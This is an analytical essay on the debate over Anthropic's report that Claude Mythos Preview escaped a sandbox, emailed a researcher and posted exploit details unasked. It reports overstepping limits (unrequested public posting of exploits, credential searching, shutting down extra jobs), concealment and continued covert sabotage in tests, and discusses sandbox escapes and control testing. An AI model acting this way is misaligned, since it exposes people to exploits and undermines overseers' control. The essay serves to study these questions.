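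The essay probably had few readers. The *Toolkit Modules* section of the a.i.commons newsletter lists a dozen posts from December 2025 and January 2026, and none shows more than three likes or comments. Those posts are older than the essay, so they are only a rough guide. No news outlet or well-known commentator seems to have picked the essay up. Its main complaint, about who gets to use the model, circulated much more widely than the essay did.

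### From a staged escape to a cartel

The group behind the essay is not hostile to AI. A month before Anthropic announced the model, the EAARTHNET team (2026), in *On the Bullshit of AI Backlash and the Commons We Forgot*, dismissed calls to ban AI as attacks on the tool instead of on the people who restrict access to it. The team compares AI companies to the landlords who enclosed England's common pastures in the eighteenth century, arguing that the companies take knowledge that belonged to everyone, lock it up and rent it back. It blames "Achievers", a type from Susanne Cook-Greuter's theory of adult development, meaning people who are rational and efficient but treat life as a contest they must win.

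On its website, the AI Commons urges people to run AI models on their own hardware if they can, and demands that companies open the remaining models to public audit. A powerful model that only selected organisations may use is close to the opposite of what the group wants, so it would probably have objected to Project Glasswing even without the escape test. That doesn't make the objection wrong, but it helps to explain why the essayist moves so quickly from the email to the programme.

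“The Anthropic scam?” begins by saying that Anthropic gave the model a sandbox, asked it to get out and report back, and watched it do so in an experiment "designed to let it happen". By the end, the essay claims that the model did not escape and that Anthropic instead let it out "on a leash".

The essayist then treats the sandwich as evidence that nobody was in danger. A researcher who thought something terrible might happen would not have gone to the park for lunch, the essayist argues, so the test cannot have involved a serious breach of a live system. The essayist calls the email a performance rather than a taunt, because the prompt told the model to send a message if it succeeded. The essayist finds the public posts "more interesting" but thinks they also fell within the model's instructions.

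"The Anthropic scam?" treats the event as minor and explains the alarm by the order of Anthropic's announcements. According to the essay, the company first declares the model too dangerous to release, then presents itself and its partners as the only people who can be trusted with it. The essay calls this "the Achiever's playbook", in which a company creates a problem, presents itself as the solution and uses the resulting fear to gain power.

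The last step of the argument is about the danger the essayist takes seriously, which is that a few corporations will hold the best tools for finding software flaws, use them to protect themselves and leave everyone else exposed. The essayist calls Glasswing a cartel and describes its launch as the "enclosure of cybersecurity". The essayist thinks readers should ask who belongs to it, what the members do with the flaws they find, and why these companies deserve the public's trust.

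These steps depend on one another less than the essay implies. Whether the test was trivial or frightening does not determine whether Glasswing is a good programme. The conclusion also requires the model to be very good at hacking, and the essay itself calls it the "most powerful vulnerability-hunting tool ever created". So although the essay ends by dismissing everything but the sandwich as theatre, its main complaint relies on Anthropic's most important claim about the model, which many others who mocked the email doubted.

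### The appeal to David Graeber

The essay's subtitle, "The Bureaucracy of the Escape", leads into its mention of David Graeber, the anthropologist who wrote about debt and pointless work. According to the essay, Graeber taught us to notice small, absurd details because they show the gap between an official story and what really happened. It does not refer to any particular book.

Graeber appears often in the group's writing. In *The Debt We Forgot How to See*, Netherton describes his conversations with people in finance and large corporations who privately admitted that they could not say what their work was for. Graeber's term for such work was "bullshit jobs". If the people doing a job think it should not exist, their employer's account of why it matters is doubtful, and an embarrassed remark can reveal this better than an annual report.

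The method is somewhat appealing when applied to the escape test. The lunch, a detail rarely found in films about dangerous machines, suggests an ordinary working day and usefully corrects the more excited retellings.

But Graeber's office workers were admitting something their employers would rather not hear. Anthropic itself volunteered the detail about the sandwich in a footnote, and Sam Bowman, the researcher in question, repeated it on X. If the company was staging a drama, as the essayist believes, the sandwich could easily have been part of it. The essayist trusts this one detail because it seems too dull to be theatrical, while other critics took it as proof of theatre.

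The park detail can also be read in a less comforting way. The researcher was testing whether a model could get out of its container, and he was somewhere else when it did. The test may have been safe enough to leave alone, or Anthropic may have supervised it too lightly, and his eating a sandwich in the park is consistent with both.

### The essay and the system card

The essay's most serious error concerns the public posts. The essayist first calls them "unprompted", as Anthropic does, but a few paragraphs later puts the word in sceptical quotation marks and describes the model as "explicitly instructed to find ways to demonstrate its success". In Anthropic's account, the simulated user asked the model only to escape and send the researcher a message.

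The phrase about demonstrating success probably comes from the system card, where Anthropic interpreted the posts as an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". "The Anthropic scam?" seems to have turned this suggested motive into an order. A model asked to report its success to one person might plausibly have concluded that more proof would be welcome, but that does not mean anyone asked it to publish the details. The mistake matters because the posts are the only part of the story that the instructions do not cover.

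The essay also gives the full text of the email as "I'm out". Anthropic has not published the text, and the essay cites no other source. The words may be meant as a joke or a paraphrase, but they appear in quotation marks and the essay's argument about tone depends on them. Readers outside the company can't tell from the system card whether the model was gloating, apologising or simply reporting.

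People who found the story terrifying filled the same gap. In *The Mythos Anomaly*, the model politely asks for the evaluation to pause. In *Your entire browsing history, private messages and financial details could be released*, a press article reposted on a sports forum, the model tells the researcher about its public posts "with what seemed like a boast". According to the article, the email must have ruined his appetite. The essayist may have been answering this kind of "post", since the essay scoffs at fears for people's search histories and cryptocurrency wallets. But the article's opening does not mention a prison or a jailer, the two images the essayist quotes, and nothing else connects the article to the essay.

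"The Anthropic scam?" includes another questionable quotation when it says that the model is neither a chatbot nor a writing assistant but, by Anthropic's "own description", a "vulnerability-finding machine". The system card calls it a large language model and assesses it as a general one, with findings on its warmth, its humour and the quality of its creative writing. The confusion is understandable, because Glasswing's members could use the model only for cybersecurity and most of the launch publicity was about software flaws. But it makes the escape seem more routine than it was, because finding a hole in its own container is less surprising for a machine built to find them than for a model that can also write stories and hold a conversation.

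The claim that the researcher felt relaxed goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's footnote calls the email "unexpected", a word the essay leaves out. If he did not expect the model to escape, he had every reason to enjoy his lunch, however serious an escape would be. His calm beforehand reflects how likely he thought an escape was, and can't be used to judge how serious the escape was.

Anthropic later wrote of the early versions' behaviour that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent", although it thought the risk had been manageable. The essayist may doubt that concern, but the detail about the sandwich does not disprove it.

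The system card also does not support the statement that Anthropic designed the experiment to let the model out. The company described the sandbox as "secured" and wrote that it was "meant" to reach only a small number of services. Understanding AI likewise reported that the model was not supposed to have access to the internet. The essayist treats the invitation to try to escape as if it guaranteed that the model would succeed. Whether the invitation makes the result unremarkable is a separate question.

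The essay is more convincing when it plays down the risk of the model running away. The computer the model escaped from did not hold its weights, so "on a leash" is a fair description of where the model itself remained. The essayist could also have cited Anthropic's system card, which reports that an early version refused, even under pressure, to copy out its weights or steal cryptographic keys during the 24-hour review before internal release. In one case, it told the user about hidden malicious instructions instead of following them. The review missed the reckless behaviour that followed, but these results fit the essayist's view that a runaway AI was not the main worry.

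### The complaint about large companies

The essay describes Project Glasswing as a club for Google, Apple, Nvidia and "a handful of other tech giants", then urges, "Ask who is in Project Glasswing." Anthropic had answered much of this question on the first day. A launch-week newsletter, AI for the rest of us' *Dead Things and Dangerous Models*, printed the full list of named partners, which included a bank, JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. The group was also larger than a handful, with more than 40 technology firms and other institutions according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026). The question is still worth asking about the organisations that Anthropic counted but did not name in its launch announcement.

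The essayist accuses the partner companies of lobbying against people's right to repair their own devices, collecting personal data by default and building backdoors into their products, but gives no examples. The charges make little sense for a foundation that supports free software. The prediction that the members "will not use it to protect you" is too sweeping. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, and a fix to Linux reaches people who have never paid any of these companies.

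Still, the members decide where to look first. A hospital that depends on obscure software from a small supplier may gain little from a search of Google's code, and before June it could not use the model to search its supplier's software unless it was on Anthropic's list. Tech Brew cited an Axios report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure in the US, had no access to the model in April. Large banks and cloud companies therefore had a defensive tool that the agency lacked. This unequal access supports the essay's conclusion better than anything about the sandwich does.

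The same Tech Brew article points to a problem that the essayist did not foresee. Members of the private chat group told Bloomberg that they got into the model without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. In the essay, the access restrictions keep the public out too well, but at least one group of outsiders got past them. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the breach had affected its own systems.

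The expansion of Glasswing in June and the public release of Fable 5 reduced the concentration that the essayist feared but did not end it. Fable 5's safeguards kept the abilities discussed in the essay mostly limited to approved users.

People with no connection to the AI Commons had made the same complaint within days of the launch. In an open letter to AI companies dated 10 April, cablepull (2026) wrote that many people in the security community were tired of "AI theater". The letter criticizes the contradiction between announcing an existential threat and giving it first to the most powerful corporations on the planet, and calls for outside scientific scrutiny of the companies' claims. Its argument is stronger because it is not about the email and so doesn't depend on the escape being a sham.

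### Other jokes about the email

On 7 April, users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers and technology enthusiasts, began discussing Anthropic's system card. The thread had 373 comments after eight hours. One user, refulgentis, opened a list of "Fun bits" with the escape and the sandwich. The list also included a comparison of how often different Claude models used emoji and a saga that Mythos had invented when someone kept typing "hi", in which eleven animals set out to defeat "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The user was amused by the email, treating it as one more odd thing the model had done, and did not suggest that Anthropic had made it up.

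Some replies were more serious. A user called esafak repeated the sandwich story and hoped that Anthropic would work harder on alignment, adding, "We are courting trouble." Another commenter found the email "simultaneously hilarious and deeply unsettling", which is probably how many readers felt. A third, apparently replying to the footnote, joked that "AGI will be televised", as if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) had arrived in a scene from a television show.

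The harshest comment in the thread quoted the footnote and called it "unnecessary dramatisation". The sandwich detail made the commenter doubt the purpose of the release and the validity of the results. The commenter also saw a contradiction in a model that was supposedly Anthropic's best aligned and yet too dangerous to release "because it hacks its own sandboxes". That reason is wrong, since Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its skill at attacking other people's software. The commenter also mocked a different incident, in which the model searched for login credentials it lacked, and asked what kind of sandbox would have left them within reach.

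The complaint about style is partly fair. A technical report of more than 240 pages could have left out the researcher's lunch and noted only that he was away from his desk. But a colourful footnote is poor evidence that the report's measurements are wrong. Even this commenter did not doubt that the new model would improve on its predecessor.

A podcast episode of 10 April also treated the sandwich as publicity. According to StationLM's *Anthropic’s Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta* (2026), a summary of the episode, the launch appeared to be highly coordinated public relations. The signs it lists include the timing of a thread on X and the "sandwich story detail", which it presents as ways of generating excitement about a model that most people could neither use nor check. Companies routinely coordinate their announcements, though, so careful promotion does not show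 that a story is false.

By late April, when news of the breach spread, the jokes had moved on to Anthropic's competence. In one online discussion, a participant quoted a news report that the model had escaped a "secured" sandbox and remarked that it didn't sound secure. Another suggested that Mythos was "pure myth". The first joke raises a real objection, since Anthropic has never explained how well it had built the sandbox. But a weak sandbox would also make the company's safety work look worse, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that Anthropic told the story to flatter itself. The news report also claimed that nobody had told the model to escape or send the email, so some of the mockery was aimed at a version of events that Anthropic had not given.

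The jokes share a tone but contradict one another. The AI Commons essay presents the sandwich as the one honest detail and the model as formidable. The Hacker News critic thought the sandwich showed that the footnote was contrived, and the people joking about the breach thought the container was weak.

### How common the ridicule was

Mockery of the email seems to have been a small part of the scepticism about Mythos. On Hacker News, far more jokes were about Anthropic's refusal to release the model. One commenter compared it to a book "so good its banned from prisons". The user gessha sarcastically begged for access to fix a trivial piece of code, and sheeshkebab asked to be woken when the model could do laundry. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public, or wanted to raise its valuation before selling shares.

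All the datable examples come from April, most from the first few days. Nobody seems to have counted the jokes on X or Bluesky, where short ones spread fastest, so the total could be much larger than the surviving discussions suggest. Some writers considered ridicule but decided against it. The launch-week newsletter that listed Glasswing's partners described "too dangerous to release" as sounding like marketing nonsense, but added that "in this case it might be true".

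## Does the instruction to escape make the result unremarkable?

In the Lemmy discussion of Business Insider's report, one commenter complained that Anthropic had "literally asked" the model to break out of its sandbox and was then shocked when it did. Another replied that the point was to find out whether it could, and that its success showed it was more advanced than earlier models, which had been unable to. The complaint is the mockers' best argument, and *The Anthropic scam?* makes it too, claiming that the software "did exactly what it was asked to do".

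Each commenter was partly right. Because a simulated user told the model to escape, the escape shows what the model can do but almost nothing about what it does when left to itself. The commenter who defended the test was wrong about earlier models, though, since some of them could already get out of badly built sandboxes. How impressive the escape was therefore depends mainly on how good the sandbox was.

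### What the simulated user asked for

The complaint covers most of what the model did, but not all of it.

| Action | Did the simulated user ask for it? | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox | Yes | Capability |
| Gaining broad internet access | Not by name, but the message probably required some access | Capability |
| Notifying the researcher | Yes | Capability |
| Posting details of the exploit on public websites | No | Propensity |

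Anthropic listed the internet access among the "additional, more concerning actions", alongside the public posts. This seems unfair if "concerning" means that the model went beyond its instructions. The simulated user wanted a message to reach someone outside a sandbox that could contact only a few services. Unless one of those services could carry the message, the model had to get past the restriction. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic mentions what appears to be the same incident and says the model was explicitly instructed to find a way round network restrictions, which would make gaining internet access the task itself. The AI Incident Database summarises the instructions in much the same way.

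Anthropic's wording is partly defensible. Sending one email does not require broad internet access, and a more cautious model might have looked for a narrower route or stopped to ask. But a model exploiting a flaw in a network restriction may not be able to choose how much access it gets, and Anthropic did not report whether a narrower route existed. The company may also have been concerned about the skill involved, since an exploit with several steps is more worrying than the use of an obvious gap. That would be a reasonable concern about capability, but the public posts raise a different concern, and Anthropic's phrase does not separate the two.

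According to the same passage, the simulated user was an AI "investigator" model taking part in an automated audit, so "literally asked" is true only indirectly. For each model it audits this way, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Besides playing the user, the investigator can invent tools and their results, rewind a conversation or, since a recent update, connect the model under test to a real but isolated computer.

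An AI model probably wrote the instruction telling Claude Mythos Preview to escape, perhaps from an outline by a member of staff. Claude Mythos Preview was still following an instruction, so the escape was not independent behaviour. But the instruction's origin may explain why the researcher did not expect the email, since someone who starts hundreds of sessions may not know which of them will end in an escape.

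### What obeying an instruction can show

The risk that a model causes harm on its own initiative is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The simulated user told the model to escape, which pushed the chance of trying close to 100%, so the test measured only the chance of success.

Tests of hacking skill normally instruct the model to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, states that testers "explicitly directed" the model to attack and gave it network access. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of its ten attempts. No model had finished it before, and the institute estimated that the work would take a person 20 hours. The instruction doesn't make this less impressive, because the test couldn't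 have measured the model's skill without it.

A likelihood ratio shows how the same observation can be strong evidence of capability but weak evidence of propensity. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true, or odds of 1 to 9.

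| Hypothesis about the model | Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can reliably get out of sandboxes like this one | It escaped when told to | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| It tends to break out uninvited | It escaped when told to | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 10.4% |
| It tends to go well beyond its instructions | It posted the exploit unasked | 10% | 2% | 5 | 36% |

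A model told to leave such a sandbox will usually succeed if it can do so reliably, and otherwise only by luck. Seeing the escape therefore raises the odds that the model is highly capable from 1:9 to 16:9.

The escape barely changes the estimate of whether the model would break out uninvited. An equally skilled model that would never do so would still follow the instruction, so the escape is about as likely either way. The table shows a small difference because a model inclined to break out might persist a little longer. Other figures would change the results, but this ratio will stay close to one as long as both kinds of model follow the instruction.

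Models don't always do as they are told, so whether a model obeys tells us a little about which requests it will accept. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) instructed a range of models to escape from deliberately flawed sandboxes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset and used refusal language in about 46% of its runs. The Claude models they first tested almost never did.

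The fact that Mythos was following instructions is not very reassuring, because a stranger might one day be able to instruct it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, asked what reason there was to think that Mythos would have refused to look for flaws in important software if criminals had asked. In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mowshowitz pointed out that an attacker can split a job into smaller requests that look innocent out of context.

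### What the public posts add

Nobody asked for the posts, so they are the only part of the episode that provides much evidence about propensity. But the ratio of 5 in the table may be too high, because Anthropic selected the incident from many sessions for being striking, and even rare behaviour is likely to appear in a large enough sample. If a generally careful model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something like this in any session, the chance of at least one such incident over 2,300 sessions would be about 90%. Finding one would therefore hardly distinguish a careful model from a reckless one. Most sessions in the audit probably gave the model no exploit to publish, so the number of comparable sessions must be much smaller. Nobody outside the company can work out how surprising the posts were without that number.

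Other evidence in the system card makes it less likely that the posts were a fluke. During ordinary internal work, both early versions of the model and the final one very occasionally put confidential information on public web pages to share it with Anthropic employees. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in these cases, which made up fewer than two in a million of the model's responses, and then added further protections.

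This suggests the model may have posted its work on public web pages for convenience rather than to boast, without giving enough thought to who else could see it. That would still be a bad propensity in a model that writes exploits, but it has little to do with wanting to escape.

Evidence about whether a model would break out uninvited has to come from situations in which nobody asks it to. Anthropic did find the same technique in the model's training, where the model was using the internet to take shortcuts on its tasks. After some later incidents that Anthropic's audits had not predicted, its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* announced new tests aimed directly at such behaviour. One gives the model a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits, in a set-up that contains a fault, so the model has a reason and perhaps an opportunity to exceed those limits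 but no instruction to do so. A test like this is much better evidence of the model's propensity to break out than one that begins with an order to escape.

### How good the sandbox was

Sceptics can also argue that the sandbox must have been weak. The Lemmy commenter who defended the test suspected this, believing that the people running it had no formal security training. That seems to misread a remark quoted by another commenter, which described engineers without such training who asked the model to find software flaws overnight and did not identify who built the sandbox.

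Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update provides better support. It says that the company's sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured", and cites the part of the system card that contains the escape test. Anthropic revised the update on 10 April, but none of the changes it listed affected that admission. The company therefore seems to accept that its own mistake helped the model get out, although it didn't say what the mistake was. It also limited the admission to faults that could let out an attacker "as competent as Mythos Preview", which does not imply that just anyone could have escaped.

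By April 2026, AI models had already escaped from badly configured sandboxes. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute built 18 sandboxes with known flaws or common set-up mistakes, each inside a second sandbox for safety. They told the models to escape but not which weakness to look for. The larger models available before Mythos Preview comfortably solved the easier tasks, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty and never at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts.

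That improvement is easy to exaggerate. The newer models could process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, 40 times the limit for the older ones, and longer attempts produced better results. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same higher limit as Mythos Preview, so it is a fairer comparison. Based on the failures that Marchand and colleagues counted, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in about 66%, so the new model was clearly better, but its predecessor could already do much of this. In every attempt that Mythos Preview failed, its sandbox had stopped responding, typically because an attempted exploit had crashed it.

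If the sandbox had an ordinary fault, a sceptic may fairly conclude that the escape test shows nothing remarkable, but the result could still matter because ordinary faults are common. Marchand and colleagues note that the easiest weaknesses in their study are typical of programmers' tools and hastily built tests, and that many attempts cost only about a dollar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a standard container alone. The researchers' own sandboxes had unintended faults, and models found four ways out that bypassed the planted weaknesses. If specialists in sandbox escapes can overlook such faults, a hole in Anthropic's sandbox doesn't suggest unusual incompetence, and other companies' sandboxes probably have similar holes.

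"Escape" can mean reaching the internet from inside a sandbox without permission, or breaking out of the sandbox and taking control of the machine that runs it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's …* objected to the phrase "hacking Anthropic" because of this distinction, writing that Mythos Preview had sometimes got past restrictions on internet access but was not known to have run anything on Anthropic's systems outside its sandbox.

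Marchand and colleagues count only the second kind of escape, in which the model reads a file on the machine outside the sandbox. Anthropic's description of the test mainly concerns internet access, so Mythos Preview's escape may have been of the first kind. If so, the results from the flawed sandboxes are only an indirect guide to how hard that escape was.

### The sandbox that held

The most useful evidence for the sceptics is a harder test, in which outside testers put an early version of the model in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. To escape, the model needed to find a previously unreported flaw, and it found none. The system card does not name the testers, but their simulated attacks closely resemble those of the AI Security Institute.

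This is a better measure of the model's limits than the escape test, because we know roughly what the model was up against. It suggests that careful engineering could still contain the model in early 2026, at least for as long as the testers let it work. It also makes a known weakness or set-up mistake in the escape test's sandbox more likely, but doesn't prove there was one. The model did find new flaws in other software, sometimes after a very long search, and Anthropic had more opportunities to observe it than the outside testers.

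A longer attempt might still have succeeded, since Anthropic treated the testers' results only as a minimum. In the same round of testing, the early version also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the AI Security Institute's previously unsolved simulation in three of ten attempts.

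The institute had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI hacking ability was growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, it estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

None of this shows that the newer version could have escaped from the well-built sandbox, but another company's model later did something similar. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article by the security firm Sophos, mentions an OpenAI agent that left its sandbox through a zero-day vulnerability. Sceptics can cite the failed test to argue that people exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do in April, but it is much weaker evidence that a good sandbox will hold later models.

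These results have a further limit, which favours the sceptics. The AI Security Institute wrote that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A real company might notice an intruder before the attack was complete, whereas the researcher in the escape test apparently learned what had happened from the model.

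### Two more worried readings

Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, treated the escape as one sign that people could lose control of advanced AI. They urged policymakers to consider, as well as what criminals might ask of such a model, what it might do when given a difficult goal, some freedom and imperfect restrictions. The escape test is a poor example of that scenario because getting past the restrictions was the goal.

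However, their argument doesn't depend on the example. Their table matches four groups of behaviour to the institute's warning signs, and those groups include neither the escape nor the public posts. They do include the model searching for credentials, hiding what it had done and shutting down more jobs than it had been asked to. Nobody requested any of that, so the objection that the model only did what it was told doesn't apply.

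Verma and Tkeshelashvili also cite the AI Security Institute's tests, in which the model did not start any sabotage on its own but was about twice as likely as its predecessors to continue sabotage already under way, usually covertly. The testers had written the beginning of the story for the earlier models too, and those models carried on less often. This weakens the objection that the testers prompted the sabotage, much as the simulated user had asked for the escape. The escape test has no such comparison with earlier models.

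The commentary by thezvi is harder for sceptics to dismiss because it accepts that the escape was requested. It concludes that the ability to break out "on request" has many implications, including that anyone who restricts the model should assume it can find a way round the restriction if it has enough reason to. thezvi recommends asking the model to demonstrate every way out before using it anywhere new, fixing each one until it finds no more, and then assuming that others remain. On this view, the instruction makes the test useful because it reveals a hole before the model has another reason to look for one.

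A sceptic can answer that the well-built sandbox held, and that ordinary work seldom gives a model such a strong reason to get out. That is a fair objection to assuming that every restriction will fail, but hardly to testing them. Anthropic was already doing something close to what thezvi recommends. It says it increasingly used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, and expected that the model would then be "somewhat likely to fail" to break out of them, provided it had not deliberately held back during the search. This method therefore requires some confidence in the model's propensities as well as its skill.

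A more basic disagreement is whether a model's disposition can be judged separately from its capability. Anthropic took some comfort from the good record of its earlier models, but thezvi argued that Claude Opus 4.6 might have behaved well only because it knew that misbehaviour would fail. If so, its record is weak evidence about a successor that can succeed, because a badly disposed but incapable model would behave just as well.

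The available evidence only partly fits this theory. When early versions of Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions during internal use, Anthropic found that the attempts were never subtle and often failed. A model that acted only when it expected to succeed would not have behaved this way, although Anthropic could count only the attempts it detected.

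## Was the story marketing?

People who dismissed the Mythos announcement as hype made at least three different accusations: that Anthropic invented the escape, that it exaggerated a real one, and that it told a true story because doing so was good for business. Each accusation needs different evidence, and the last could be true even if the system card is entirely accurate.

Hardly anyone claimed that the escape never happened, and none of the better-known critics seems to have. Even *The Anthropic scam?* accepts that the model got out and sent the email. No outsider has confirmed the escape, but it is easy to believe because other models had already escaped from badly configured sandboxes and Sam Bowman told the story under his own name.

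Accusations of exaggeration were much more common. On 9 April the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the "Mythos drama" "BS from self-delusion" in a post on X that NewsX reproduced. His charge fits badly with the marketing theory, because self-deluded people believe what they say. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun was still blaming leaky sandboxes for rogue AI agents in the autumn.

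The idea that AI companies profit from fear is older than Mythos. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, recalls that David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it frightened governments into making rules that would suit it. Ingram also quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who joked that OpenAI's Sam Altman had raised the company's valuation by warning that its product would destroy humanity. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), Om Malik went further, arguing that the model's name encourages people to accept a story instead of checking it. He described Anthropic's manner as "authority posing as confessional cosplay", which would make admitting to an escape a way of looking important.

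Most of the dispute was about how good the model was at finding and exploiting software flaws. That dispute is only indirectly relevant to the email, because a company that exaggerated its security results might also have exaggerated an anecdote.

### The Firefox figures

Davi Ottenheimer made the most detailed case that Anthropic had exaggerated six days after the launch, in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. It focuses on Anthropic's Firefox test, which gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in a version of the browser, with five attempts at each group. The model produced a full exploit in 72.4% of the 250 trials, but almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic repeated the test without crashes from those two flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%.

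Ottenheimer concluded that the "step change" Anthropic had announced was almost negligible. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, appeared to have found the same two flaws and failed only to turn them into exploits, so Ottenheimer thought Mythos Preview's only advantage was in completing that mechanical step.

The 72.4% figure measures how reliably the model found its way to the two most exploitable flaws, not the share of browser flaws it could exploit. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and building the exploit was the hard part. Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to do it with the same set of flaws. In the reduced test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. It could use four separate flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably.

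Ottenheimer is more persuasive about where Anthropic put its evidence. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws appeared in the launch announcement and an accompanying blog post, but the system card's cybersecurity chapter contains no count, false-positive rate, comparison with conventional tools or independent reproduction of the results. Ottenheimer cited a Tom's Hardware report that the "thousands" rested on only 198 manual reviews. A sample of that size can support a larger estimate, but readers needed to know how Anthropic had chosen it and how many of the reviewed reports were wrong.

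The email story doesn't follow this pattern. The system card included both the story and its caveats from the start, and mostly people outside Anthropic repeated the story without the caveats.

Ottenheimer also complained that no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding. Their launch statements praised the opportunity and the collaboration but didn't name any flaws. Better evidence came from Mozilla, which was not a named partner. By 22 April, it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox. That total doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, but it is hard to reconcile with Ottenheimer's description of the threat as "ALL marketing and no real results".

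### Small models and the same flaws

Many sceptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Fort, describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder, but one small model worked out the whole problem and another came close, while a third classed the code as robust.

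Fort acknowledged the test's limits. AISLE had shown the models the vulnerable function, often with a hint about what to look for, so they never had to search a large program for it. The models could not run code or use tools. None came up with the method Mythos Preview used to deliver its FreeBSD attack, though several suggested alternatives that AISLE did not test. Fort wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree", and objected only to the impression that no other model had such abilities.

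An obvious objection is that most of the work is finding the right few lines among millions. Fort answered that cheap models can look everywhere. This might work if they were good at recognising safe code, but a follow-up test suggested that most were not. AISLE showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they correctly called it safe in only six of the 18 attempts. Run across a whole operating system, models like these would raise so many false alarms that the real flaws would be hard to find, unless something else filtered the results. Fort drew the same lesson and argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE sells that kind of expertise, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

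The experiment gained influence partly through repetition, and much of what looked like independent agreement among experts came from the same blog post. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the people who quoted the experiment included Ottenheimer, Gary Marcus, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Cal Newport. As a reader pointed out in the comments, Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* counted it twice, once as Fort's work and once as a separate finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who had only passed it on.

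AISLE's test didn't require the small models to escape a sandbox, so it isn't direct evidence about the escape. The closest comparison is the research on flawed sandboxes by Marchand and colleagues, in which older models also escaped from the easier ones. In both studies, weaker models could do part of what made Mythos Preview famous.

### How large an improvement?

Newport also argued that Mythos Preview continued a trend. Language models had been exploiting known flaws since 2024, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Newport called this "solid incremental progress". It is, but Mythos Preview also failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

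Newport suspected that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, and advised readers to discount AI companies' claims until someone else had checked them. The UK's AI Security Institute checked some of the claims about Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of the model finished the attack in six of ten attempts, according to Shah.

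These results support both the trend Newport described and Anthropic's alarm. Six extra steps are an incremental gain, but the last steps of an attack give the attacker control. The institute cautioned that its networks had no active defenders. That weakens the most frightening coverage, which imagined criminals breaking into any infrastructure they liked, but it doesn't support the claim that the model was ordinary.

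The institute's evaluation shows that the model was skilled, so Anthropic had no need to invent that part of the email story. But the evaluation cannot confirm that the escape happened as described, and by Newport's own standard the story remains unverified.

### Disclosure and publicity in the email story

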